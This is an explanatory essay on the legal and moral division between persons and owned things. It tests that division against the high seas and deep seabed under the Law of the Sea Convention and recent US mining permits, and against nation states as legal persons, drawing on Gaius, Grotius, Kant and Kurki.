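# Is everything either a person or a thing someone owns? Oceans, nation states, animals and robots

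## The claim that everything is either a person or somebody's property

Lawyers and moral philosophers in the Western tradition commonly sort the world into persons, who hold rights, and things, which are there for persons to own and use. The German Civil Code follows this division, setting out rules on persons before rules on "things and animals". In openDemocracy's *The struggle for nonhuman rights*, an advocate of legal personhood for certain animals describes a "thick legal wall" between persons and things, which are "slaves to persons". In *Legal Personhood*, the legal theorist Visa Kurki (2023) calls the full view the "Orthodox Inventory of the Universe", in which no division is more basic and whatever is not a legal person is a legal thing.

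In its shortest form, the claim is that everything is either a person or something that a person owns. Oceans, nation states and animals all look like counterexamples, but for different reasons. Nobody owns the oceans. A nation state cannot be bought, but it is an odd sort of person because it is not a human being. People do own animals, but cruelty laws give them less freedom than owners are supposed to have. More recently, the argument has extended to robots. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued for keeping them firmly in the property category, and the philosopher David Gunkel has questioned whether two categories are enough.

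### Four claims in one

Four separate claims travel together under the slogan, and an entity can be an exception to one of them while leaving the rest alone.

- The exhaustiveness claim: everything is either a person or a thing.
- The exclusiveness claim: nothing is both a person and a thing.
- The ownership claim: every thing has an owner, or at least could have one.
- The free-use claim: owners may treat what they own as they like.

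The slogan requires only exhaustiveness and ownership. If whatever is not a person is a thing, and every thing has or could have an owner, then whatever is not a person has or could have an owner. People who use the slogan usually also assume exclusiveness and free use without saying so. Exclusiveness means that nothing can be both a person and a thing, and free use is why it matters so much which of the two something is. Anyone who proposes a third category, neither person nor thing, denies exhaustiveness.

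A banana satisfies all four. It is a thing and not a person, somebody bought it, and the buyer may eat it, mash it or let it rot. A listed (heritage-protected) building is also a thing and not a person, and its owner can sell it or leave it to a niece, but may not do whatever he or she likes with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives the example of a building in a historic district, which the owner may use as a shop, a home or a hotel but may not knock down to put up a skyscraper. The building is still private property, and only the free-use claim fails.

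Such a building can be said to have protected status, because the law limits how even its owner may treat it. The limits serve the neighbours, the town and future generations, and nobody thinks the building itself cares how it is treated. So when the free-use claim fails for an object, it is still an open question whose interests the limits serve, and they need not be the object's own.

The ownership claim can be read in two ways. The stronger reading, that every thing has an owner, is false because a fish that nobody has caught has no owner. Whoever catches the fish can become its owner, and jurists use the Roman term *res nullius* for things that are unowned but can be owned. The weaker reading is that every thing could have an owner, and the fish is consistent with that. Only a thing that the rules in force prevent anyone from owning would refute it.

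### What an owner has

The free-use claim fits even ordinary objects poorly, given what lawyers mean by ownership. In a 1961 essay quoted in *Ownership and Possession*, the jurist Tony Honoré listed eleven "standard incidents" of ownership common to most legal systems. An owner has the right to possess the thing, use it, manage it (deciding who else may use it and how), take the income from it, and dispose of the capital by selling, consuming or destroying it. The owner is secure against losing it by someone else's decision. Ownership can pass to heirs and does not expire on a set date. When a lesser interest such as a lease ends, what the tenant had returns to the owner, which Honoré called residuarity. The other two incidents are burdens. The owner must not use the thing harmfully, and Honoré remarked that no owner anywhere may use a possession to poke a neighbour in the ribs. Creditors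 can also have the thing seized for the owner's debts.

The standard description of owning therefore includes a limit on the owner. For example, the banana's owner may not throw it at a cyclist. The listed building differs from the banana because its owner also faces a limit on what happens to the building itself.

This view is called the bundle theory. *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’* sorts the contents of the bundle using the vocabulary of Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who noticed that "a right" can mean several things. The banana's owner has a claim against everyone else that they not take it, because they have a duty not to. The owner also has a privilege of eating it, meaning that no duty forbids it. Finally, the owner has a power to sell it, which changes who holds the claims and privileges, and an immunity against other people selling it without the owner's permission.

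The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some theorists reject the view of property as a bundle of rights and insist that it is a substantial relation between a person and a thing, as ordinary speakers suppose. Some defenders of the bundle view concede that the right to exclude others matters more than the other rights. Larissa Katz and Hanoch Dagan put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda for how a resource is used. These positions give little support to the idea that owners may use their property however they like, since a right to keep others out of a building is compatible with a ban on demolishing it. The dispute does affect how sharp the category of property is. The encyclopedia's entry suggests that if public agencies take over enough decisions about a building, the "owner" begins to look like a steward carrying out society's decisions. Ownership would then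 be a matter of degree, which the dichotomy does not allow for.

### From Gaius to Austin

The dichotomy is usually traced to the *Institutes*, a textbook that the Roman jurist Gaius wrote around 160 AD. In it he arranged all of the law under persons, things and actions (roughly, lawsuits and other means of redress). Trahan (2008), in *The Distinction Between Persons & Things*, credits Gaius with being the first to set persons and things in apparent opposition, but adds that he defined neither word and gave no test for telling them apart. Kurki (2017), in *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations*, doubts that Gaius meant to classify everything that exists. The law of persons in the *Institutes* is about people's statuses, such as free or slave, Roman or foreign, head of a household or under someone else's power, and slaves appear both there and among the things. Kurki seems to be right, because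 Trahan's own survey of Roman usage also puts slaves under both headings, which would be a mistake if the headings were exclusive categories rather than topics in a textbook.

For more than a thousand years jurists copied Gaius's sentence but rarely developed it, until humanist scholars in the 16th century set out to turn the Roman texts into a system. Hugues Doneau, a French law professor, tied being a *persona* to three statuses: liberty, citizenship and a place in a family. The German jurist Hermann Vultejus concluded in a 1613 commentary that a slave is a human being but not a person. Kurki thinks Vultejus was the first to deny slaves legal personality, but Bersani (2024), in *Persona, Homo, Res*, quotes a 1588 edition of François Hotman in which slaves already have no *persona*.

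According to Bersani, the boundary hardened because jurists kept comparing the serfs of their own countries, whom they came to count as persons, with slaves, whom they classed as things. By 1725 Johann Gottlieb Heinecke could call it a most certain axiom that, in Roman law, anyone without a status is a thing and not a person. Iberian jurists who wrote about the slave trade had resisted going that far. Luis de Molina held that dominion over slaves gives a master fewer rights than dominion over cattle, and he listed ways in which slaves could acquire goods of their own.

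Gaius did not define a thing, but Hugo Grotius, the 17th-century Dutch jurist, defined it as whatever is external to man and in any way useful to him. Trahan observes that by "man" Grotius evidently meant the mind, because his list of things includes a man's own body, life and honour as well as trees and houses. Grotius then had to add a class of inalienable things so that a man's body, life and honour could not be sold. Leibniz, who hoped to build up the law from simple terms as Euclid had built up geometry, made the person the subject of a right, the thing its object and the action its cause. He too allowed exceptions. A thing could be the subject of a right, as when someone bequeathed a bridle to a horse, and a person could be the object of one, as when a family member was under another's power.

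Immanuel Kant gave the legal distinction between persons and things its moral weight. He held that things have only a price and can be replaced by something of equal value, while persons have dignity and cannot be replaced in that way. The second formulation of his categorical imperative, the supreme principle of his ethics, says that one must never treat humanity, in oneself or in others, merely as a means, but always also as an end. One may use things merely as means. Selkälä and Rajavuori (2017), in *Traditions, Myths, and Utopias of Personhood*, argue that the border between persons and things was porous until jurists built Kant's formula into law. Until late in the 18th century, people could still liken an animal on trial to a human being, but after Kant they could not. Dignity now depended on the capacity for moral action, which seemed to exclude some humans too, although the philosopher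 Christine Korsgaard disputes that this is the most likely reading of Kant.

German jurists of the early 19th century gave the division between persons and things its modern legal form. Anton Thibaut defined a thing as "whatever is opposed to person". Friedrich Carl von Savigny equated legal personality with the capacity to hold rights. He thought only human beings had this capacity naturally, but that the law could artificially extend it to "juridical persons" such as corporations. John Austin, who had studied in Bonn, brought the vocabulary into English in lectures he began giving at University College London in 1829. Austin reported the continental doctrine that human beings without rights are things, but rejected it, because for him "person" meant much the same as "human being" and slaves were persons.

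This history rules out the argument that lawyers have always divided the world this way, but it doesn't refute the dichotomy itself, because a recent classification can still be right. A striking number of the people who developed the dichotomy made exceptions to it as they went.

### Who counts as a person

A legal person is usually defined as anyone or anything that holds legal rights or bears legal duties in its own name. Applying this definition requires an account of what it means to hold a right, and there are two competing theories. Suppose Maria owes Ali money. According to the will theory, Ali has a right because he controls Maria's duty, meaning he can demand payment or let her off. According to the interest theory, he has a right because her duty serves his interests. Ali has a right under both theories, but they differ on beings that have interests but cannot make legal choices.

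Kurki argues that legal persons and right-holders are not the same group under either theory of rights. On the will theory, a newborn baby holds no rights because it cannot enforce or waive anything, yet Western legal systems count it as a person. On the interest theory, the baby does hold rights, because other people's duty not to hit it serves its interests. But a law against beating dogs serves dogs' interests in the same way, so dogs also hold rights, though Western legal systems count them as nonpersons.

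One way to avoid this problem is to define a legal person by the capacity for rights, as many lawyers in continental Europe do. The legal system confers this capacity, which comes before any particular right. Kurki replies with an imaginary woman, Solveig, who can own property and enter contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequences. She has the capacity that private lawyers have in mind, but it would be strange to call her a legal person. Raffael Fasel has suggested reserving the term for holders of fundamental rights, which keeps the distinction clear and means that the dog, with its lesser protections, is not a legal person.

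Kurki's solution is to treat legal personhood as a bundle, much like ownership. The bundle includes protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, standing in court, the power to make contracts for oneself, legal responsibility for one's actions, and immunity from being owned. Infants have the passive items, and most adults also have the active ones. Kurki admits that this replaces the sharp borders of the older definition with fuzzy ones. It also weakens the claim that nothing can be both a person and property, because immunity from ownership is one of several items that can be held separately. An entity could have an owner and still hold some of the others.

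Moral personhood is distinct from legal personhood. A moral person, in Kant's familiar sense, matters for its own sake, and nobody may use it merely as a means. Many philosophers, however, reserve the term for moral agents, who can deliberate and act on moral reasons. Peter Singer thinks sentience is enough for ultimate value but calls only self-conscious, rational beings persons. On any of these usages, legal and moral personhood do not imply each other. People who found a company want it to hold assets separately from its members, without claiming that it has dignity. Slaves were moral persons even though legal systems enforced their sale. Kurki points out that moral reasons can even favour legal personhood for something with no moral standing. For example, the European Convention on Human Rights protects the property of companies, probably as a way of protecting their shareholders.

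### Three meanings of "thing"

"Thing" is at least as confusing a term as "person". Kurki finds three meanings of it in legal writing. The word can mean anything that is not a person, as Thibaut and Hegel used it. It can mean a right or a duty. Gaius counted the right to let rainwater fall on a neighbour's roof as an "incorporeal thing", and English lawyers still call a right to sue a "chose in action", *chose* being French for thing. Or it can mean an object that can be owned, such as the land, clothing, gold and silver that Gaius listed as "corporeal" things.

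If "property" means rights and duties, the slogan is false, because a banana is not a person, a right or a duty. What the slogan claims depends on which of the other two meanings we choose.

If "thing" means "nonperson", then "everything is either a person or a thing" means "everything is either a person or not a person". No discovery could disprove that, but it doesn't imply that anything has an owner. Anyone who concludes from it that everything is either a person or somebody's property still has to show that nonpersons have owners or could have them.

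If "thing" instead means "ownable object", the claim that everything is either a person or a thing has real content, and a single counterexample would refute it.

The number seven is a counterexample to the claim that everything is either a person or somebody's property. It is not a person in law or in morals, and nobody owns it. It is hard to see how anyone could own it, since no one could keep others away from it or hand it over to a buyer. (Kurki notes that a long string of digits can be intellectual property, but that gives nobody title to seven.) Redefining "thing" does not rescue the claim. If "thing" means "nonperson", then everything is either a person or a thing, but seven is a thing that nobody owns. If it means "ownable object", then all things can be owned, but seven is neither a person nor a thing.

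| Claim | "Thing" means nonperson | "Thing" means ownable object |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustiveness | True by definition | False of the number seven |
| Exclusiveness | True by definition | Open to counterexamples |
| Ownership ("could have an owner") | False of the number seven | True by definition |
| Free use | False of a listed building | False of a listed building |

Much of the claim's appeal comes from switching between two meanings of "thing". "Whatever is not a person is a thing" is true by definition if "thing" means anything that is not a person, and "a thing is something one can own" is true by definition if "thing" means anything that can be owned. Neither meaning makes both statements true.

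Kurki recommends the ownable-object meaning as more useful, without calling the other meanings mistaken. He objects that the nonperson meaning groups together cars, quarks and ideas, which have nothing of legal interest in common. Nonpersons do not all lack rights, since animals are nonpersons and hold some rights on the interest theory. Nor do they share the role Leibniz gave to things, which is to be what rights are about. A duty requires somebody to do something or refrain from it, and the matching right is about that same conduct. Property rights also have an object, such as a mobile phone, which an owner can sell and a thief can steal. The right not to be murdered has no such object. It concerns the victim's body, but not in the way that ownership concerns the body of a pet, which people can sell and steal.

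If we know that something is property, on the other hand, we know a good deal about it. Its owner can probably sell it, give it away or destroy it, and taking it without permission is theft. Ownership sometimes also determines whom officials must deal with. In Finland, animal welfare officers can typically address their decisions only to an animal's owner or possessor. Kurki suggests the term "legal nonperson" for the leftover category. A lawyer can still call quarks and ideas "things" without contradiction, as long as they draw no conclusions about ownership from the word.

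A defender of the slogan may fairly reply that it was never meant to cover numbers, and restrict "everything" to physical objects and living beings. Kurki thinks that even then some beings are neither persons nor property, and cites the medieval outlaw, whom the law stripped of a person's rights without making him anyone's property. For the rest of the physical world, the restricted slogan holds only if every part that is not a person can at least be owned.

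## Oceans: things nobody can own

The open ocean is not a person, and under current law no state, company or individual can own it. Roman jurists already listed the sea among the things that nobody could own.

### What the Romans left out of ownership

Gaius began his account of things by separating those that people can own privately from those they cannot. In Poste's 1904 translation of Gaius, *Institutes of Roman Law*, people cannot privately own sacred things because the Roman people have consecrated them to the gods above, by a law or a decree of the senate. Religious things belong to the gods below. A landowner could make part of his own field religious by burying a body there, if he was responsible for the burial, and the plot was then no longer private property.

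*Justinian's Institutes*, a textbook that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century, says that sacred things belong to no one, not even the gods, because nothing under divine law is anybody's property. Theatres and racecourses belonged to the city as a corporate body rather than to any individual, so they are not exceptions to the claim that everything is either a person or a thing someone owns.

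According to Justinian, air, running water, the sea and its shores belonged to everyone by natural law. Anyone could build a shelter on the beach or dry nets there, but nobody owned the beach. Justinian's Digest, a collection of extracts from earlier jurists, attributes much the same list to Marcian, who wrote in the third century. *El concepto de "res" en los juristas romanos, II* (Terrazas Ponce, 2012) treats that attribution as open to question. *Res communes omnium* (Dursi, 2024) concludes that, in practice, nobody could exclude anyone else from enjoying these resources.

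Fish in the sea had no owner, but unlike the sea itself, they could become someone's property. Gaius wrote that wild animals, birds and fish belonged to whoever caught them, though the captor lost ownership if they escaped out of sight or became hard to recapture, even if still in sight.

### Grotius and Selden

Grotius based his case for free navigation on this difference between the fish and the sea. He published *Mare Liberum* anonymously in Leiden in 1609, and later explained that he had wanted to hear people's opinions first, "like a painter skulking behind his easel" (quoted in *Grotius & the Freedom of the Seas*, Armitage 2004). He was partisan because the Dutch East India Company had retained him to justify its capture of a Portuguese galleon, and Portugal claimed the right to keep all foreigners out of the Indian Ocean.

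Grotius begins his argument with a story about where property came from. In *The Free Sea*, Richard Hakluyt's English translation of the book, he supposes that at first everything was open to everyone's use. Food and drink were the earliest exceptions, because nobody else can eat what one person has eaten. People then extended ownership to clothes, which wear out, and to fields and orchards, because there was not enough land for everyone to use in common. They acquired all these things by occupation, which means taking physical control. They seized movable objects, and they built on land or marked its boundaries.

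Grotius drew two conclusions from this history:

- If nobody can occupy a thing, nobody can own it, because all property began with occupation.
- If one person can use a thing and still leave enough for everyone else, it should stay common for ever.

Grotius thought nobody could own the ocean, because it was too vast to possess and ships could cross it without using it up. The Portuguese relied on an imaginary line instead of garrisoning the sea as people garrison land. Grotius remarked that if drawing lines were enough, geometers would long ago have taken the earth from us and astronomers the heavens. He thought sailing somewhere first gave them no claim to it either, since a ship's passage creates no lasting right.

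Whether people can occupy the sea is a separate question from whether they ought to leave enough for others, so either conclusion could be wrong even if the other is right. Grotius supported the moral conclusion with an example about fire. If I refuse to let you light your torch from mine, I wrong you even though the fire is mine, because it would burn just as well afterwards. A state that blocks shipping has even less excuse, because it doesn't own the sea.

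Grotius also made several concessions. Someone who fenced off a creek with stakes could keep other people from fishing in it, and the Roman magnate Lucullus had made a little seawater private by cutting through a hill at Naples to bring it to his estate. A man who built on the shore owned the ground under his house until the sea took it back. States could agree on which of them would try people arrested in which waters, but the agreement bound only those states and gave none of them property in the sea. Grotius also allowed that fishing, unlike sailing, might in a sense take something from the sea.

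The English jurist John Selden replied in 1635 with *Mare Clausum*, "the closed sea". The full title of the 1652 translation, *Of the dominion or ownership of the sea two books*, includes his thesis. In the first book he argues generally that the sea is "capable of private dominion" as much as the land is, and in the second he argues from history that the sea around Great Britain has always been part of the island's empire. The title of a 1663 edition of *Mare clausum* calls the king "lord and proprietor" of that sea. This claim of ownership goes further than the jurisdiction that Grotius was willing to grant by agreement.

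The two men were partly arguing about different waters. Grotius had said he was asking about the whole ocean, not a bay or a strait, while Selden was mainly defending English control of the seas around Britain. But Selden's general thesis, if true, would also refute Grotius's view of the ocean. According to a 2016 introduction to Grotius's *The Freedom of the Seas*, Grotius's view became international law over the following centuries, and the British and American navies enforced it.

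Technology has since weakened both of Grotius's premises. Satellites and patrol ships let a state watch a large area of water and turn others away, and companies fix drilling platforms to the seabed. Mining firms now apply for tracts of ocean floor bounded by lines on a chart, much like the line he ridiculed, except that a modern navy could enforce them. One user also may not leave enough for others, since industrial fishing fleets can deplete a stock and ore that one company lifts is no longer there for another. Only navigation still fits his description fairly well. If the sea were unownable only because nobody could occupy it, Selden would now have the better case, but the main obstacle to owning it today is a treaty.

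### The Law of the Sea Convention

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea divides the ocean into zones. A state's rights generally shrink with distance from its coast.

| Zone | Where it is | Who has which rights |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coastal baseline | The coastal state has sovereignty over the water, the airspace and the seabed, but foreign ships may pass through peacefully |
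| Exclusive economic zone | From there up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) | The coastal state has sovereign rights over fish, minerals and other resources, but other states may sail, fly and lay cables |
| High seas | Water beyond these zones | All states may sail, fly, fish, lay cables and do research (Article 87), and none may claim sovereignty (Article 89) |
| The Area | Seabed beyond national jurisdiction | No state may claim sovereignty, and nobody may appropriate any part of it (Article 137) |

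Sovereignty is authority to govern a place, which is different from owning it. Article 89 is about sovereignty and does not mention private owners. Still, a person who claimed to own a square kilometre of the high seas would need title under some country's law, and no country has the authority to grant title there.

The United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* deals directly with ownership of the deep seabed, known as the Area. Article 136 makes the Area and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". Article 137 bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of the Area, and bars states, people and companies from appropriating any of it. The International Seabed Authority acts for mankind. It must share the financial benefits of mining fairly, with particular regard to developing countries, and adopt rules to protect marine life.

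Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty sets a parallel rule for outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies. It bars nations from appropriating them by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The mention of occupation is important because Gaius and Grotius thought that an ownerless thing gets its first owner that way. Lawyers still disagree about whether people can own material they remove. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own what they extract from an asteroid, though not the asteroid itself.

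### One point in the Pacific

These rules treat things differently even when they are within a few kilometres of each other. An example is a single point in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a region of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico beyond any state's jurisdiction.

Nobody can own the water above the international seabed, because it is part of the high seas. Article 135 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea specifies that the seabed rules do not change the status of that water.

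A tuna swimming through that water has no owner. If a crew catches it lawfully, it belongs to them or their employer, much as Gaius would have said. Fisheries agreements may limit how many tuna the crew can take. A crew that exceeds its quota breaks the law, but it has not stolen the fish from a previous owner.

The seabed below holds nodules, which are lumps of rock containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Under the Convention, nobody can acquire a nodule while it lies there, or merely by picking it up. A company that lifts nodules under the Authority's rules can sell the minerals. If a company lifts them outside those rules, Article 137 requires the Convention's parties not to recognise its title. One country's courts might therefore recognise a company as the owner of a nodule that another country's courts treat as unowned.

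Ocean water, unlike the tuna, is a counterexample to the claim that everything is either a person or a thing someone owns. Because water is physical, it remains a counterexample even if the claim is limited to physical things to exclude numbers.

### The dispute over American mining permits

The nodule is harder to classify, and governments now disagree about it. The United States never joined the Convention, and under its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 it treats mining in international waters as a freedom of the high seas, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). On this view a nodule is like the tuna, and nobody owns it until someone with the right licence lifts it. The Act expressly disclaims American ownership of the seabed itself.

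President Trump ordered faster reviews of seabed mining in April 2025. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the permits, began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, welcomed the change in *TMC Welcomes NOAA Rule Modernizing Deep-Seabed Mining Permits for U.S. Companies* (2026). Its combined application covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, up from about 25,000 in its April 2025 application, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

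NOAA had not issued a commercial mining permit by late November 2026. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the agency expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify the combined application. Certification does not itself allow mining. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) notes that an environmental impact statement and more public comments would follow. Van Dyke's industry newsletter article, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, reports that a NOAA official promised the agency would issue its first commercial permit within 12 months.

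In May, NOAA certified The Metals Company's application to explore a separate tract of about 122,000 square kilometres. Two conservation groups have since sued over the certification. In the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), they complain that NOAA kept the relevant documents from the public. The lawsuit is about procedure under American law and may not settle who can own a nodule.

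A broader objection comes from international law. *China's Xiamen joins the bid to host High Seas Treaty secretariat*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that conservation coalitions, many developing countries and some developed ones accuse the United States of bypassing the Authority and privatising the common heritage of mankind. The wording of Article 137 supports the critics. It is less clear that Article 137 binds a country that never joined the Convention, which depends on whether enough states accept the rule for it to have become customary law. The critics' case also has a practical weakness. The Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining, so companies currently have no working way under the Convention to own the nodules they want.

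### Could the sea have an owner after all?

Article 137 gives the ownership claim some support. It vests all rights in the seabed's resources in "mankind as a whole", so perhaps the nodules do have an owner, and the owner is everybody. Through the Authority, mankind manages the nodules, takes income from them and can refuse miners permission. These powers resemble items on Honoré's list of what owners have. But the same article says the resources cannot be transferred while they are in the ground. It is also doubtful that mankind is a legal person, since it does not sign contracts or go to court and the Authority acts in its place, rather like a trustee.

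Grotius noticed that "belonging to everyone" is ambiguous. When people said that God gave all things to mankind, they meant that anyone could use them. Property in the modern sense means that what is mine cannot be yours in the same way. If being open to everyone counted as having an owner, "every thing has an owner" would no longer imply that anyone may keep others out. In any case, the clause about mankind's rights covers only the seabed's minerals, and no article gives anyone ownership of the water of the high seas.

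Another reply is that people do own parts of the sea. Lucullus had his seawater, and a captain who fills a tank on deck can presumably sell the water. States also lease out the seabed near their coasts. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of US federal waters. An exploration lease is much less than ownership, but it gives a company rights over part of the ocean floor.

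These cases show that "nobody can own the oceans" is too broad. It is true only of the high seas and the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. But that is most of the ocean, so even if someone can own a creek at Naples, the claim that everything is either a person or a thing someone owns still fails.

The objection I find most serious for the counterexample would be that the ban is only a convention.

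States could rewrite the Convention. They made a similar change when they created exclusive economic zones and took control of the resources in waters that had been open to everyone. Repealing the seabed rule would be harder because the Convention's parties agreed in Article 311 not to amend the common heritage principle, but states made that agreement too and could change it.

All of this is true, so "unownable" has to mean unownable under the rules in force. But the objection also applies to human beings. If "could have an owner" means "could have an owner under some possible law", then they could have owners too, because past laws allowed slavery. Being ownable would then no longer distinguish things from persons. To keep the distinction, a defender has to ask what people can own under a particular legal system, and under the present one they cannot own the high seas.

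### Why having no owner does not protect the sea

The high seas have often been less safe because nobody can own them, even though an owner can usually use up or destroy what they own. If a fishing crew leaves a tuna in the water, it has no claim to it later, and another crew may catch it the next day. So each crew has a reason to take as much as it can, even if all of them would be better off with a larger stock. An owner of the whole fishery could limit the catch and keep the benefit.

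E-International Relations' *Why the High Seas Treaty is a Landmark Moment* (2025) describes the high seas as a "tragedy of the commons" and lists overfishing and plastic pollution among the results. In allAfrica's *The BBNJ Agreement*, a former president of Seychelles writes that people too often treated these waters as "vast, ownerless and beyond meaningful protection".

Protecting something takes rules separate from those on ownership. A listed building has an owner and strong protection, while for a long time much of the high seas had neither. Some legal systems have tried to protect rivers by making them legal persons, but governments have chosen to protect the high seas by regulating what people do there.

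Their main new instrument is the agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, or High Seas Treaty, which governments adopted in June 2023 after almost two decades of negotiation. It gained its 60th ratification on 19 September 2025 and entered into force on 17 January 2026, according to High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. Membership passed 100 in September 2026, when countries including Germany, Canada and Australia joined, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). Nigeria joined in November.

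The treaty gives no one title to international waters, but its parties can set up marine protected areas there. They must also assess the environmental effects of planned activities that may cause substantial pollution or significant harm in those waters. allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN* adds that the parties will share benefits from marine genetic resources, such as organisms useful for making medicines, although the benefit-sharing rules don't cover fishing.

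Many of the treaty's institutions do not exist yet. At their first conference, in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027, the parties have to establish a secretariat and decide how the scientific and other subsidiary bodies will work and how to release funds. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* warns that the scientific body, which will review proposals for protected areas, may not have members until the second conference.

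## Nation states and corporations: persons that are not human

Nobody owns a nation state or the high seas, but a state still fits the dichotomy because it is a person in international law. Under Article 1 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a state must have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Only 16 countries have ratified the Convention, all of them in the Americas. Lawyers elsewhere still cite it because, according to the textbook chapter *International Legal Personality*, it restates criteria that custom had already established.

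Under Article 4 of the Montevideo Convention, a state's rights depend on "the simple fact of its existence as a person under international law" and not on its power to enforce them, so Tuvalu has the same basic rights as China. Article 2 makes a federal state a single person, so Mexico is a person under international law but Jalisco, one of its states, is not.

### What each meaning of "person" costs

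If "person" means legal person, the state fits the dichotomy, since it is a person and nobody owns it. But the word then conveys little. In *People and Persons* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the business-law professor Eric Orts quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1926 that the everyday meaning of "person" was as irrelevant in law as the dryness of solids is to a dry wine. A defender of the dichotomy can rely on this legal meaning, but can then no longer argue that a state has dignity because it is a person.

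If "person" means a human being, the state is a counterexample to the slogan that everything is either a person or a thing someone owns, since it is not human and nobody owns it. It is also a counterexample if "person" means a moral person, unless a state matters for its own sake. The moral reading keeps the word's moral force but conflicts with the law, which also treats universities, churches and companies as persons.

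A state has debts and treaties that none of its citizens has. In 2015 the British government paid off bonds that had refinanced, among other things, debts from the South Sea Bubble of 1720. Everyone who had been alive when Britain took on those debts was dead, and no living citizen had owed the money. Such debts count against the reply that a state is just many human beings and that the slogan was about individuals. That reply is enough for a crowd at a football match, which isn't a person or anyone's property but which nobody thinks refutes the dichotomy.

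### Ruling a country and owning it

Governing a place is different from owning it, both on land and at sea. A winegrower in Alsace owns her vineyard, but the French state taxes her and decides which pesticides she may spray. When Germany annexed Alsace in 1871, the growers came under a new government without selling their vineyards. Governments can also own property in places they do not govern, such as an office building in a foreign capital.

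European monarchs often blurred this distinction. They inherited countries, received them as dowries and pledged them for loans, and Grotius tried to put these practices into legal order. Brett explains in *The subject of sovereignty* that Grotius thought sovereign power belonged to both the political community and its ruler, much as sight belongs to both the whole body and the eye. The ruler could hold the power as a usufruct, which in Roman law is a right to use something and take the income from it without selling or damaging it. Grotius thought most kings held their crowns on these terms, but others held them as full property and could sell their kingdoms or leave them in their wills. One of his examples was Attalus of Pergamum, whose will the Romans read as leaving them his kingdom along with his goods. Later writers called kingdoms held as property patrimonial kingdoms. Grotius thought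 a king could acquire one by conquest, or when a desperate people submitted to him unconditionally.

Grotius knew the objection that free people are not merchandise. He replied that selling a state transfers only the permanent right to govern its people, so each subject remains as free as before. This may show that selling a state is not selling slaves, but it weakens the idea that anyone owned the state. On his account, the buyer gets an office and its revenues, and the political community still shares sovereignty with the buyer.

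He also held that a people could give itself up to a king as an individual could sell himself into slavery. Jean-Jacques Rousseau rejected the comparison in *Slavery*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). He argued that a man who becomes a slave at least gets his keep in return, but a king gets his own living from his subjects, and he asked what a people would be selling itself for. The German jurist Christian Thomasius had already noticed that the doctrine was circular. Its defenders said that the kings who may sell their kingdoms are those with patrimonial kingdoms, and that a patrimonial kingdom is one that its king may sell.

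Straumann's *Early Modern Sovereignty and Its Limits* traces early ideas about what sovereigns owe to others partly to the Roman rules on usufruct, the right to use property that belongs to someone else. A ruler who resembles the holder of such a right may use something but must hand it on undamaged.

### Kant on acquiring states

Kant rejected the practice of acquiring states as property in 1795, the year Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left of Poland. In *Perpetual Peace*, he proposed preliminary articles for a treaty among states, the second of which would forbid anyone to acquire an independent state "by inheritance, exchange, purchase, or donation".

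Kant allowed that the ground a state occupies is property, but he held that the state itself is a society of human beings, which nobody else has any right to command or dispose of. He compared it to a tree trunk with its own roots. Grafting it onto another state, he argued, would end "its existence as a moral person, reducing it to a thing", and contradict the idea of an original contract, without which he thought nobody could have any right over a people. He applied the same reasoning to rulers who hired out their troops for other people's wars, as the Landgrave of Hesse-Kassel had done in the American War of Independence, because they used their subjects, and used them up, as if they were things.

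Kant here applies the person/thing dichotomy to states and classes them as persons. But the phrase "moral person" is misleading to modern readers. Jurists of his time used it for a group of people that could hold rights as a unit, in contrast to a "physical" person, meaning an individual human. The passage therefore doesn't show that Kant thought a state matters for its own sake. His complaint about the soldiers suggests that he was at least partly concerned with the people inside it.

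The article applies only to future acquisitions, so a ruler who already held a country could keep it for a while, though Kant added that the ruler could not postpone restoring its freedom indefinitely. It is unclear whether the article allows a state to choose to merge with another. Kant's image of the graft suggests that it does not, but every method he lists is a deal that rulers could make without their people's consent, and he said that a state may dispose of itself. East Germany's elected parliament voted in 1990 to join the Federal Republic, and it would be strange to say that this reduced anyone to a thing.

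### The Congo Free State

Ninety years after Kant wrote, King Leopold II of Belgium personally acquired a state in central Africa about 75 times the size of Belgium. Around the time of the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, he persuaded the great powers to recognise his private association as the government of the Congo basin. The Belgian parliament allowed him to be head of both Belgium and the Congo Free State on the understanding that the link between them was purely personal, so the Congo Free State was not a Belgian colony.

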